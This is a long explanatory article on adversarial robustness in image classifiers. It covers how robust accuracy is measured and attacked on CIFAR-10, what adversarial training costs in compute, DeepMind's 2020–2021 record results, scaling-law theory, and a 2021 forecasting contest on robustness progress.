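# Computing power and adversarial robustness: how far scale goes, and whether it takes an industrial lab's budget

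## How adversarial robustness is measured and why it is expensive to train

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving the right answer when somebody alters its input to make it fail. Most of what researchers know about it comes from image classifiers, networks that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list. The defence that has held up best is adversarial training, in which an attack alters images during training and the network learns from the altered versions. It only partly works, and each training step takes roughly ten times the computation of an ordinary one. This has led to a long-running argument over how much computing power alone can improve robustness, and who can afford it.

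### One photograph and the 8/255 limit

Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes. Researchers train on 50,000 and test on the remaining 10,000. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so the network receives 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255. The usual rule lets an attacker raise or lower each number by at most 8. To a person, the altered photograph normally still shows the same object, perhaps slightly mottled, but a network with standard training almost always misclassifies it. One such network on RobustBench, the public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, correctly classifies 94.78% of the unaltered test images and 0.0% of the attacked ones.

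The altered horse is an adversarial example, and the threat model is the set of rules the attacker must follow. In the usual threat model, the attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights, and may add any change δ that moves no single pixel value by more than ε. This is called an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε, after the norm that measures a change by its largest entry. Programs usually rescale pixel values to between 0 and 1, so the limit of 8 appears in papers as 8/255. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of bigger photographs, the usual limit is 4/255.

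*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), the paper behind the leaderboard, explains that the field chose these limits so that no permitted change should alter an image's true label. This mostly holds, but *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) shows an image of a horse that no longer looked like a horse to people after an attack within the 8/255 limit. The threat model also covers only small pixel changes, and *RobustBench* warns that a good score against them does not make a classifier safe in real use, where an attacker has other options.

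Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly whatever change the attacker makes within this threat model. Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a network of useful size, because that would mean checking every permitted change to every image. Testers instead run attacks and count the images that the network still labels correctly. A successful attack proves that the network can be fooled on that image, but a failed attack may just have been too weak. Published robust accuracies are therefore upper bounds, which better attacks can lower.

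### Training against an attack

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small, the loss L being a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each image x with the worst loss anywhere within the attacker's reach:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where no entry of δ exceeds ε

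Here y is the correct label and E is the average over the data. The attacker tries to maximize the inner loss, while the trainer tries to minimize the resulting average. Finding the true inner maximum is infeasible, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated small steps. When they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so they conjectured that gradient-based attacks would not find a much higher loss. This evidence covers only gradient-based attacks and the handful of images they examined this way.

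One step of PGD is simple:

new δ = clip( old δ + α · sign(g), −ε, +ε )

The gradient g gives, for each of the 3,072 values, the direction that raises the loss. Each step has size α, and clipping keeps the total change within the limit ε. Bartoldson and colleagues use α = 2/255 and ε = 8/255, or 2 and 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. Suppose one value in the horse's flank is 120, and a random starting change has moved it to 123. A forward pass runs the altered image through the network to compute the loss, and a backward pass computes g from the loss. If a higher value would raise the loss, the step moves 123 to 125, and the next step may move it to 127. A third step in the same direction would give 129, which is 9 above the original, so clipping sets it to 128. The gradient's sign for this value may flip in later steps because the other pixels are changing too. Eight steps of 2 can cross the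 whole range from −8 to +8, so the usual ten leave a little room for changes of direction.

Using a single larger step would take far less computation. Mądry and colleagues found that at ε = 8, a network trained this way learned to handle the restricted set of examples that step generates but showed no resistance to PGD. Later one-step methods avoid this failure with varying success, but record-setting runs have mostly used ten steps.

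Many of those runs also use a different loss. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's errors under attack into two parts: images it gets wrong anyway, and images it gets right but which lie so close to the border between two classes that the attacker can push them across. Their loss, TRADES, has a term for each:

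min over θ of E[ L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ of KL(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]

The output f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two such lists differ. The first term penalises wrong answers on clean images. The second penalises any change in the output under attack, whether or not the original answer was right, and β sets the balance between the two terms. When Zhang and colleagues raised β from 0.1 to 5 on a small network, robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%.

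Robust models are still less accurate than ordinary ones on clean images, though the gap has shrunk. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models with the best ordinary classifier and found their clean accuracy was 12 percentage points lower on average. For the ten most robust models, the gap was just under 6 points.

### Counting the passes

Bartoldson and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory measure the compute for a training step in units of one forward pass. An ordinary step takes one unit for the forward pass and about two for the backward pass to the weights, or about three in all. During the attack, the backward pass only has to compute the gradient for the pixels, which takes about one unit. For TRADES with a ten-step attack, they count the units as follows:

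| Part of the step | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Clean image through the network, as the attack's reference | 1 |
| Ten attack steps, each one forward and one backward pass | 20 |
| Clean and altered image through the network, for the loss | 2 |
| Backward pass to the weights, for both images | 4 |
| Total | 27 |
| Ordinary training step | 3 |

That is nine times the compute of ordinary training, and other estimates are a little higher. Zhang and colleagues put adversarial training at more than ten times slower than ordinary training. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) counts every backward pass as two units, so an attack step takes as much compute as an ordinary training step, and ten attack steps plus the update take eleven times as much. The difference comes from the counting method, and "about ten times" is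 a fair summary for a ten-step attack.

A factor of ten would not by itself make the method unaffordable. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) trained a small network, ResNet-18, against PGD on CIFAR-10 in just under two hours of GPU time. With weight averaging, a standard refinement, the network reached 50.5% robust accuracy on a strong test. The method becomes expensive when ordinary training already takes a lot of computation, which the factor then multiplies.

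The first reason robust training takes so much compute is that it needs larger networks. An ordinary network only has to separate the training images, but a robust one has to separate whole boxes around them, which requires a much more curved boundary between classes. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks predicted the same class for every image, although they learned well from clean images. Robustness research therefore moved to the larger members of the WideResNet family of convolutional networks, which are named by depth and width. Debenedetti and colleagues report that one forward pass takes 10.5 billion floating-point operations (FLOPs) for WideResNet-28-10 and 77.6 billion for WideResNet-70-16.

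Long training schedules also add to the compute required. At 27 forward passes per image, WideResNet-70-16 needs about 2 trillion FLOPs each time it trains on one small image. A common schedule of 400 rounds through the 50,000 training images brings the total to about 4 × 10^19 FLOPs. Debenedetti and colleagues report that a run of this length on a large WideResNet took more than 16 days on four V100 GPUs, a data-centre chip from 2017. That is slow for a university group, but feasible.

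### How testers attack a finished model

For years researchers also tested their defences with PGD, and many of the results overstated robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced much of the problem to two causes. PGD uses a fixed step size, so it can stall well short of the worst case. It also follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, and that gradient rounds to zero when the network is extremely confident. A defender can cause this by accident, since multiplying all the network's output scores by a large constant leaves PGD with no gradient to follow but doesn't change the network's decisions. On one published CIFAR-10 model the gradient was zero for almost every pixel, and dividing the scores by a constant made the attack work again.

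Their replacement, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings. The first is a version of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls. The second uses the same search with a loss that doesn't change when the model's outputs are rescaled, and targets each of nine wrong classes in turn. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the image that changes the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, ignores gradients and changes the image by trial and error, with up to 5,000 queries. Each attack runs only on the images that withstood the earlier ones, and an image counts as robust if all four fail. Croce and Hein retested more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases the score was lower than the published one, and for 13 models it fell by more than 10%.

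AutoAttack remains the standard tool for measuring adversarial robustness, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) confirms. It also takes enough computing power to be a constraint for small groups. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports results for only a quarter of the test images because of limited computing resources, and its scores are about half a point higher than the leaderboard's.

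A defence can withstand a fixed set of attacks but fail against others. Adaptive attacks address this by targeting the specific defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of it and no limits except the threat model. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences this way, although the defenders had already tried adaptive attacks of their own. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that this kind of test cannot be automated.

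### What RobustBench ranks

RobustBench combines the two approaches. Its staff run AutoAttack on every model, invite outsiders to find attacks that lower the model's accuracy further, and rank the models by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. The historical starting point of the CIFAR-10 list is the network of Mądry and colleagues, with a robust accuracy of 44%. In April 2026, the Livermore group's network led the list with 73.71%.

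The corrections can be large. MeanSparse, a method that adds an operation to a robust network, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first. An attack that accounted for the added operation lowered the score to 73.10%, which put it second. Bunzel, who uses the AutoAttack column, still calls it the most robust model. A defence built on neural differential equations fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when attackers reused adversarial examples made against its underlying network. A third model dropped from 18.50% to 7.40% after little more than extra restarts of Square Attack. Margins of a point or two near the top of the list therefore deserve some caution until people have tried hard to break the models.

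To keep the standard test meaningful, Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of classifier: those that have zero gradients almost everywhere, behave randomly, or run an optimisation loop while answering. These features tend to make attacks harder to run without making the model much more robust. New entries also need a public paper, and the researchers must normally share the trained weights.

For each model, the leaderboard lists clean accuracy, the AutoAttack score, the best known robust accuracy, a warning where the test may be unreliable, the use of extra data, the architecture and the place of publication. It doesn't list training cost or the institution behind the model, so readers have to check the individual papers to see whether spending more leads to a higher rank. Debenedetti and colleagues complained in 2023 that none of the popular benchmarks took training cost into account.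 Pan and Yao made a related complaint in 2026, that entries differ so much in architecture, training length and data that a higher rank may reflect either a better method or just a bigger training run.

### Scaling laws and synthetic images

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to many training runs of different sizes and then use to predict larger ones. Language-model developers made the idea popular, because it let them choose the settings of a very expensive run from a series of cheap ones. A common form is

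L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights in the network, D the number of training examples, and the other letters are constants from the fit. The second term shrinks as the network grows and the third as the data grows. E is the floor, the loss that would remain at infinite size. The exponents decide how painful progress is: if α were 0.25, halving the second term would take a network sixteen times as large. Since training cost grows roughly with N times D, a fixed number of FLOPs forces a choice between a bigger network and more data, and the split with the lowest predicted loss is called compute-optimal. A scaling law describes one training recipe, however. It can show that this recipe runs out of road at some level of robustness, but it cannot rule out a better recipe.

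Data is a particular problem on CIFAR-10 because training soon exhausts its 50,000 photographs. Researchers therefore train a generative model on the photographs and use it to produce millions of synthetic images. They usually measure the quality of these images by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of synthetic and real images. A lower FID means a closer match. Using more computation per image can improve quality. When Bartoldson and colleagues varied only the number of refinement steps per image in one generator, five steps gave an FID of 35.54, seven gave 6.79 and twenty gave 1.82. They then included FID in their scaling law, so that poorer images raise the floor E and change how much each additional image helps.

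Synthetic images make it harder to account for the data and compute used in training. RobustBench does not class them as extra data, though it notes their number under the model's title. Debenedetti and colleagues leave the compute used to generate them out of their FLOP counts, reasoning that it is small compared with training and that many runs can share the same images. That seems reasonable for the one million images they used, but less clearly so for hundreds of millions. Pan and Yao also worry that very large synthetic sets may weaken the separation between training and test images and inflate the measured robust accuracy.

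### The industrial-lab claim

Debenedetti and colleagues write in their abstract that the best performers are often "very large models adversarially trained by industrial labs with significant computational budgets". This observation motivates their study. Their experiments vary network size, loss, attack steps, training length and data to measure how more computation affects robustness. They do not compare companies with other groups, and the paper contains no table of who trained which model at what cost.

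The two questions are how far computing power alone can raise robust accuracy and whether the best results depend on an industrial lab's budget. The second is harder to answer than it looks, because the claim about budgets conflates being a company, having a large budget and having access to large machines.

If robustness depends on being a company, through its engineers, in-house code or private data, then a company should get more robustness than a university from the same number of FLOPs. If it depends on budget, robust accuracy should rise with spending no matter who pays. Access to machines is a separate factor, since a research group can have a great deal of computing time without paying the market price for it. Livermore is a US government laboratory with no product to sell, and its study used more than 10^22 FLOPs across hundreds of training runs, about 250 times the WideResNet-70-16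 run worked out above. Its place at the top of the leaderboard is evidence against the need for a company, but not against the need for big computers.

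## DeepMind's record-setting image classifiers, 2020 to 2021

The best evidence for the industrial-lab claim comes from DeepMind, the London AI company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. In autumn 2020, the record on CIFAR-10 for networks trained without outside images was a robust accuracy of 53.74%. Three DeepMind papers raised it to 66.10% within about a year. DeepMind had the hardware, but it also published enough comparisons to separate the effect of computing power from that of better data and training methods.

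### More than 150 models in search of a recipe

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, trained more than 150 robust networks, mostly changing one thing at a time. They varied the loss, the number of attack steps, the network's depth and width, the extra data, the length of training and many smaller settings. Their test bed was WideResNet-28-10, which has 36 million weights. Training it for 200 epochs (passes through the training images) took an hour and a half on 32 cores of TPU v3, an AI chip that Google designs and rents out. The largest network, WideResNet-70-16, has 267 million weights and reached its best accuracy after four hours. At an hour and a half each, 150 runs would take those 32 cores a little over nine days. The real total was probably higher, since some of the larger networks took about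 five hours.

Most of the changes made little difference. The baseline reached 50.80%, and repeated runs varied by about a quarter of a point. Switching to TRADES added 1.1 points, using the smooth activation function Swish added 0.6, and using a running average of the weights instead of their final values added 1.4. Using sixteen attack steps instead of ten added 0.5 but took about 50% more computation. Several popular ways of altering the training images made the results worse.

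Training for 400 epochs instead of 200 also did harm, lowering robust accuracy to 50.16%. The cause is robust overfitting: after a while, the network keeps getting better at resisting attacks on its training images but gets worse at resisting them on new ones. The DeepMind team therefore kept the weights from the point in training that scored best on separate validation images. Extra computing power doesn't help if it is spent running this recipe for longer on the same 50,000 photographs.

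New photographs helped a great deal. The team took 500,000 pictures from a public collection called 80 Million Tiny Images, choosing those that looked most like the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and used an ordinary classifier to label them. They then combined everything that had worked. With the extra pictures, WideResNet-70-16 rose from 57.14% to 65.87%, a gain of 8.7 points. Network size mattered much less. With extra pictures, the smaller WideResNet-28-10 reached 62.76%, only 3.1 points below WideResNet-70-16, which needs about seven times the computation per image.

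The training recipe helped about as much as the larger network. With a network the same size as the previous record holders', Gowal and colleagues gained 3.1 points without outside images and 3.3 points with them. Part of the second gain came from choosing the images more carefully. On the baseline network, a new selection of 500,000 images beat an older selection by 0.7 points. A million images did slightly worse than 500,000, probably because the additional ones looked less like those in CIFAR-10.

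### Pasted patches and a million synthetic images

In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) started from robust overfitting and returned to altered training images, which the 2020 study had largely dismissed. Their best method was CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image onto another. It did little on its own but worked well with weight averaging. They attribute this to CutMix keeping robust accuracy steady late in training, so that the average combines many versions of the network that are equally good but make different mistakes. The 2020 study had tested weight averaging and altered images separately, so it missed the benefit of combining them.

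CutMix raised WideResNet-28-10 from 54.44% to 57.50%, and WideResNet-70-16 from 57.17% to 60.07%. With CutMix, the smaller network did as well as the larger one, seven times its size, did without it. The conference version of this work, *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), reports training for 400 epochs on 32 TPU v3 cores, which took 2.5 hours on average for WideResNet-28-10.

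Rebuffi and colleagues also tried synthetic images. They used a publicly available copy of DDPM, an early diffusion model, that had been trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs. They generated five million images, labeled them with an ordinary classifier, and kept the 100,000 that it scored highest for each class. With these extra million images, WideResNet-28-10 reached 60.73% and WideResNet-70-16 reached 63.58%. Adding CutMix raised the larger network to 64.20% but did not help the smaller one. A deeper network, WideResNet-106-16, reached 64.58%, only 0.4 points more.

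To check that a model trained on 50,000 photographs can produce useful new information about them, the team found each new image's nearest neighbour among the training photographs, the test photographs and the other new images. With CutMix, 84% of images were closest to a training photograph and 4% to a test photograph. For the diffusion model the shares were 22% and 20%, so its images were about as likely to be closest to a photograph it had never seen as to one it had learned from.

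### A hundred million synthetic images

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, went much further, varying the generator, the number of synthetic images, their share of each training batch and the size of the classifier. Training again used 32 TPU v3 cores, and 400 epochs took 22 minutes for the small ResNet-18, 2.5 hours for WideResNet-28-10 and six hours for WideResNet-70-16. These times don't include generating the images.

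The choice of image generator made a large difference. WideResNet-28-10 reached 54.44% without generated images. With a million of them, it reached 55.99% using BigGAN, 58.17% using StyleGAN2 and 60.73% using DDPM. StyleGAN2 had a slightly better FID than DDPM (2.57 against 3.15), so FID alone did not predict which images would help most. Even coloured blurs, drawn from a simple statistical fit to each class, added 0.9 points.

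For the record runs, the team used 100 million synthetic images and 2,000 epochs. At the speed of the shorter runs, training WideResNet-70-16 this way would take about 30 hours. An epoch still means 50,000 images, so the network trained on each synthetic image at most about once and had little chance to overfit. The table shows robust accuracy for each network.

| Network | CIFAR-10 photographs only | With 1 million synthetic images | With 100 million synthetic images and 2,000 epochs |
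|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.64% | – | 58.50% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 54.44% | 60.73% | 63.38% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 57.14% | 63.58% | 66.10% |

Moving from WideResNet-28-10 to WideResNet-70-16 adds 2.7 to 2.9 points in every column, or roughly one point for each doubling of the computation per image. Moving from the first column to the last adds about eight points for ResNet-18 and nine for the others. ResNet-18, which trains in a fraction of the time, ended up with a higher score than the WideResNet-70-16 that had held the record a year earlier.

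The last column changes both the number of images and the length of training, so their effects can't be separated. The 2020 results suggest that neither would have done much alone. Longer training on the same photographs lowered robust accuracy, and a network needs long training to learn from 100 million images.

On ImageNet, by contrast, extra computation improved robustness more than extra images did. The team trained a ResNet-152 on 128 TPU v3 cores. Doubling the training from 100 to 200 epochs raised robust accuracy from 40.04% to 44.44%, and adding five million synthetic images then raised it to 45.30%. The extra images helped less because ImageNet already has more than a million real photographs.

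### Why robust learning needs more examples

Theorists had given a reason to expect this need for data. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) began with a wide residual network that resisted attacks on nearly all of its CIFAR-10 training images but on only 47% of the test images. The network was evidently large enough to fit the training set, but much of its robustness did not carry over to new images.

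They then studied a problem simple enough to solve exactly. Each example is a list of d numbers and belongs to one of two classes. The lists in one class scatter around an average vector θ, and those in the other scatter around −θ. A typical entry of θ has size 1, while the noise in each number is much larger, up to about d^(1/4).

One labelled example is enough for ordinary classification. The classifier uses it as a template, multiplies it entry by entry with each new example and adds up the results. The useful part of the sum is about d, and the noise is smaller because its positive and negative parts largely cancel. An attacker can prevent this cancellation by moving every entry of the new example by ε in whichever direction lowers the sum. The sum then falls by ε times the total absolute value of the template's entries. Because the template is mostly noise, this drop is about ε · d^(5/4),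 which is much larger than the useful part when d is large.

Averaging n examples gives a cleaner template because it divides the noise by √n. The damage stays below d once n exceeds roughly ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that about this many examples are enough, and that with fewer than about ε²√d / log d, no learning algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing under attack, however much computation it uses. For images with 3,072 values, √d is about 55. This gives a rough sense of the gap's size but doesn't predict it for CIFAR-10, because the theorem doesn't specify its constants and photographs don't come from two Gaussian distributions.

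The number of extra examples needed for robustness also depends on the structure of the data. When every pixel is either black or white, a classifier can avoid needing most of them by first rounding each pixel to the nearer value. Schmidt and colleagues think this is why robustness was much easier to achieve on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

The extra examples also don't need human labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the error under attack much as TRADES does. One part depends on how much a network's answers change under attack, which can be measured without labels, so unlabelled images can reduce it. DeepMind relied on much the same idea when it let a classifier label its extra images. However, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) describes settings in which more data lowers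 a robust model's accuracy on unaltered inputs.

### Why smooth fitting needs more weights

The theoretical case for large networks comes from Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. A small constant means a smooth function, which an attacker cannot push far with a small alteration. Suppose a model with p adjustable weights fits n noisy examples of d numbers each, and fits them more closely than the noise in the labels should allow. Then, leaving out constants and logarithms, its Lipschitz constant must be at least

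√(n · d / p)

The proof works by counting functions. When the input dimension d is high, a smooth function stays close to its average value on nearly all inputs. The chance that one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L matches n random labels is therefore tiny, about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p weights can represent roughly exp(p) distinct functions, so p must be at least about nd/L² for one of them to match the labels. A smooth fit, with L around 1, needs about n · d weights, while passing through the points without being smooth needs only about n.

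CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images (n) with 3,072 input values each (d), so n · d is about 154 million. WideResNet-28-10 has 36 million weights, about a quarter of that threshold, and the formula gives it a Lipschitz constant of at least 2.1. WideResNet-70-16 has 267 million weights, which is above the threshold, and its lower bound is 0.76. These figures alone don't show that DeepMind's largest network did better because it crossed the threshold.

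That would be reading too much into the formula. Photographs don't fill all 3,072 dimensions, because neighbouring pixels are closely related, and Bubeck and Sellke expect a smaller "effective dimension" to matter instead. For MNIST they use a range of 15 to 150. If CIFAR-10's were similar, the threshold would lie between 0.75 and 7.5 million weights, and both of DeepMind's networks would be far above it. In that case, the law wouldn't explain why the larger one did better.

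The theorem also gives only a minimum size. It doesn't show that a larger network will be robust, or that training will find the smooth solution if one exists. It concerns the fit to the training examples, whereas RobustBench measures accuracy on new images under attack. It uses Euclidean distance rather than the largest change to any pixel, although Bubeck and Sellke believe a similar law holds for that measure. It also requires noisy labels and a model trained until it fits the noise, but DeepMind stopped its runs early. The 100-million-image run shows a gap between the theorem and practice. Taken literally, n · d for those images is more than a thousand times the number of weights in WideResNet-70-16, yet the extra images made the network more robust.

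Bubeck and Sellke also apply the law to ImageNet, in a passage they call highly speculative. They estimate that a good robust model would need 10 to 100 billion weights, against 0.1 to 1 billion in the robust networks of the time, and suggest that robust ImageNet models may not exist simply because nobody has built them large enough. The estimate depends heavily on the effective dimension, which they put at about a hundredth of the pixel count. They also cite another study's estimate of about 40. With that figure and their own count of 14 million images, the requirement falls to about 0.6 billion weights, within the range researchers had already reached.

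Mathematicians have since worked on the law's assumptions. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, went beyond the condition that smooth functions stay close to their average. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) addresses a case that Bubeck and Sellke left open, and *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) covers another family of data distributions. These results concern when the law holds. It has not yet been shown that a smooth fit leads to robust accuracy on new photographs.

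### Where the twelve points came from

DeepMind's own comparisons give a rough breakdown of the rise from 53.74% to 66.10% without outside photographs.

| Change | Robust accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Better recipe, same network size (WideResNet-34-20) | 53.74% to 56.82% | 3.1 |
| Larger network (WideResNet-70-16) | 56.82% to 57.14% | 0.3 |
| One million synthetic images | 57.14% to 63.58% | 6.4 |
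| 100 million synthetic images and 2,000 epochs | 63.58% to 66.10% | 2.5 |

About half of the gain came from the first million synthetic images and a quarter from the recipe. Size and longer training together account for less than a quarter, even if all of the last row counts as computing power. But this split depends on the starting network, WideResNet-34-20, which was already large, with 186 million weights. Size would account for nearly three points if the starting network were WideResNet-28-10, and seven or eight if it were ResNet-18.

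DeepMind's lead over other groups was also smaller than its gain over the old record. In October 2020, another group's method, adversarial weight perturbation, reached 56.17% on RobustBench with WideResNet-34-10. DeepMind's 57.14% was only about one point higher and came from a much larger network. The lead grew large in 2021, when the synthetic images came into use.

DeepMind's computing budget probably mattered most in the search for better training recipes. Many of the useful changes added only about a point, and repeated runs of the same recipe differed by a few tenths, so finding them took many runs, including some repeats. DeepMind routinely trained two networks for every setting. A 400-epoch run of WideResNet-70-16 took DeepMind six hours, while a similar run took more than 16 days on Debenedetti and colleagues' four V100 GPUs. On those GPUs, the 2,000-epoch record run would take about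 80 days. A group with the same hardware could perhaps wait for one run of that length but could not try 150 ideas.

Very little of this work had to be done by a company. The chips could be rented, the Tiny Images collection was public until its owners withdrew it over offensive content, and the diffusion model was free to download. DeepMind also released its trained networks and synthetic images, so other groups could use the results without repeating the search, and university-led groups have since beaten all of these scores. Copying the recipe was harder, and Debenedetti and colleagues failed when they later tried to reproduce one of DeepMind's results.

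## The 2021 forecasting contest on CIFAR-10 robustness

In August 2021, computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's research group at the University of California, Berkeley, began paying forecasters to predict how far robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would rise over the next four years. The group also asked about three benchmarks that involve no attacker. In the first year, robustness was the only one of the four to fall short of the forecast, and people have since cited this as a sign that AI safety lags behind AI capabilities. The contest gives that view some support, but less than the first-year result alone suggests.

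### Format and prizes

The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions, and the foundation Open Philanthropy provided the money. They predicted the best result anyone would achieve on each benchmark by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Besides CIFAR-10, the benchmarks were MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams from high-school to professional level) and Something Something v2 (a test of video recognition).

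Each forecast was a probability distribution over possible scores. Forecasters in such contests typically earn money under a proper scoring rule, which gives them the best expected result when they report what they really believe. The logarithmic rule is a simple example. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has probability p but reports q, and scores ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. The expected score is

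p · ln q + (1 − p) · ln(1 − q)

and it is highest at q = p, so overstating one's confidence loses money on average.

The prizes were small. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool covering all four years, and 60 to 70 people took part. That averages about $80 per person for each benchmark, or $20 for each yearly question.

### The first result

The table compares the forecasters' central estimates for 30 June 2022 with the scores on that date.

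| Benchmark | Predicted | Achieved | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

Steinhardt found the shortfall on CIFAR-10 somewhat worrying because it suggested that capabilities were advancing quickly and safety properties slowly. The contrast with the mathematics result was especially sharp, since forecasters had not expected MATH scores to reach 52% until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that forecast was aggressive.

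However, the robustness result was much less surprising than the results on MATH and MMLU, which both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, the ranges they thought had a 90% chance of containing the answer. The CIFAR-10 result was inside the interval, towards the low end of their distribution. They had expected progress but thought there was a reasonable chance of very little.

The contrast also depended on when one result was released. The 50.3% on MATH came from Minerva, a language model whose developers released the result on the day the forecasts closed. Until then the best score had been about 7%. If the result had come out a day later, MATH would also have fallen short of its forecast, and by more than CIFAR-10 did.

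Progress on CIFAR-10 is also weak evidence about AI safety in general. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a research agenda from the AI safety organisation FAR AI, argues that image classification is a poor stand-in for very advanced AI and that small pixel changes are a limited kind of attack. For example, a year of slow progress on this benchmark is little evidence of how hard it is to make a language model refuse harmful requests.

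### Were the forecasters at fault?

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a bad job. The prizes may have been too small to reward much research, and most of the forecasters' experience may have been in geopolitics. Hypermind's interface also capped how widely they could spread their probabilities on some questions, which could have made them look more certain than they were.

Other forecasts suggest that these problems don't explain the error on MATH. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who published his own predictions, thought that 50.3% would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without the cap. For MMLU, he gave a 40% chance that a wider distribution would have put the result inside his interval. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, to predict MATH scores for 2026 using software with no such cap. The June 2022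 score was already around the 75th percentile of that 2026 forecast.

There was no similar check on the robustness forecast. Hypermind's record gives some reason for caution. In 2023, Steinhardt compared its newer forecasts for MATH and MMLU with four other sets, including his own, and ranked Hypermind's last. One participant thought that Hypermind's traders knew less about AI than forecasters elsewhere, and that seeing the current score tempted the less informed to stay close to it. But staying close to the current score would have made the robustness forecast too low, and it was too high.

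A simpler explanation is that the forecasters extended the recent trend. RobustBench lists a model from NeurIPS in December 2019 with 59.53%, and the record in August 2021 was 66.56%. A straight line through those two points reaches about 70% in June 2022, very close to the forecast. Nobody recorded how the forecasters reached their number, but it was sensible if they expected the trend to continue.

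### The later dates

Steinhardt's 2023 review covered only MATH and MMLU, but robustness can be tracked through all four contest dates using the leaderboard. The middle column below gives the best score after corrections from stronger attacks. The last column gives the highest score under AutoAttack alone, including models that later attacks showed to be weaker.

| Date | Best score after corrections | Highest AutoAttack score |
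|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | 66.56% | 66.58% |
| 30 June 2022 | 66.56% | 71.28% |
| 30 June 2023 | 70.69% | 71.28% |
| 30 June 2024 | 73.71% | 75.28% |
| 30 June 2025 | 73.71% | 75.28% |

The score that settled the 2022 question was more than a year old and came from a WideResNet-70-16 that Rebuffi and colleagues at DeepMind had described in March 2021, five months before the contest began. The forecasters had expected the record to rise by 3.8 points in under a year, but it didn't change.

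It then rose by 4.1 points in the second year and 3.0 in the third, and stalled again in the fourth. It passed the forecasters' prediction of 70.4% in February 2023, about eight months late. Over the whole period it gained 7.2 points. That is just under two points a year, less than half the pace the forecasters had expected at the start. Accuracy on MATH, by comparison, rose from 50.3% to 69.6% in the second year alone.

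The last column shows how much a contest like this depends on careful testing. The 71.28% in 2022 came from the defence built on neural differential equations, whose corrected score is 64.20%. The higher figure would have beaten the forecast, putting all four benchmarks ahead of expectations. Mathematics benchmarks have less of this problem, since a correct answer stays correct when somebody tries harder to break the model.

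### A one-off gain

The forecasters may have missed because they extended a trend that could not last. The earlier gains might have come from a new supply of training images, which researchers could add only once.

Judging by RobustBench, which notes when a model used extra data, this idea is half right. The contest counted models trained on outside photographs, and those photographs had raised the record before DeepMind's work. In 2019 the best model without them scored about 53%, while the model that scored 59.53% used them. But both models in the next large jump, from 60.65% to 65.87% in October 2020, used outside photographs. Most of that gain came from DeepMind's larger network and better training recipe, which combined many small improvements, and nobody could get the same gains from them again.

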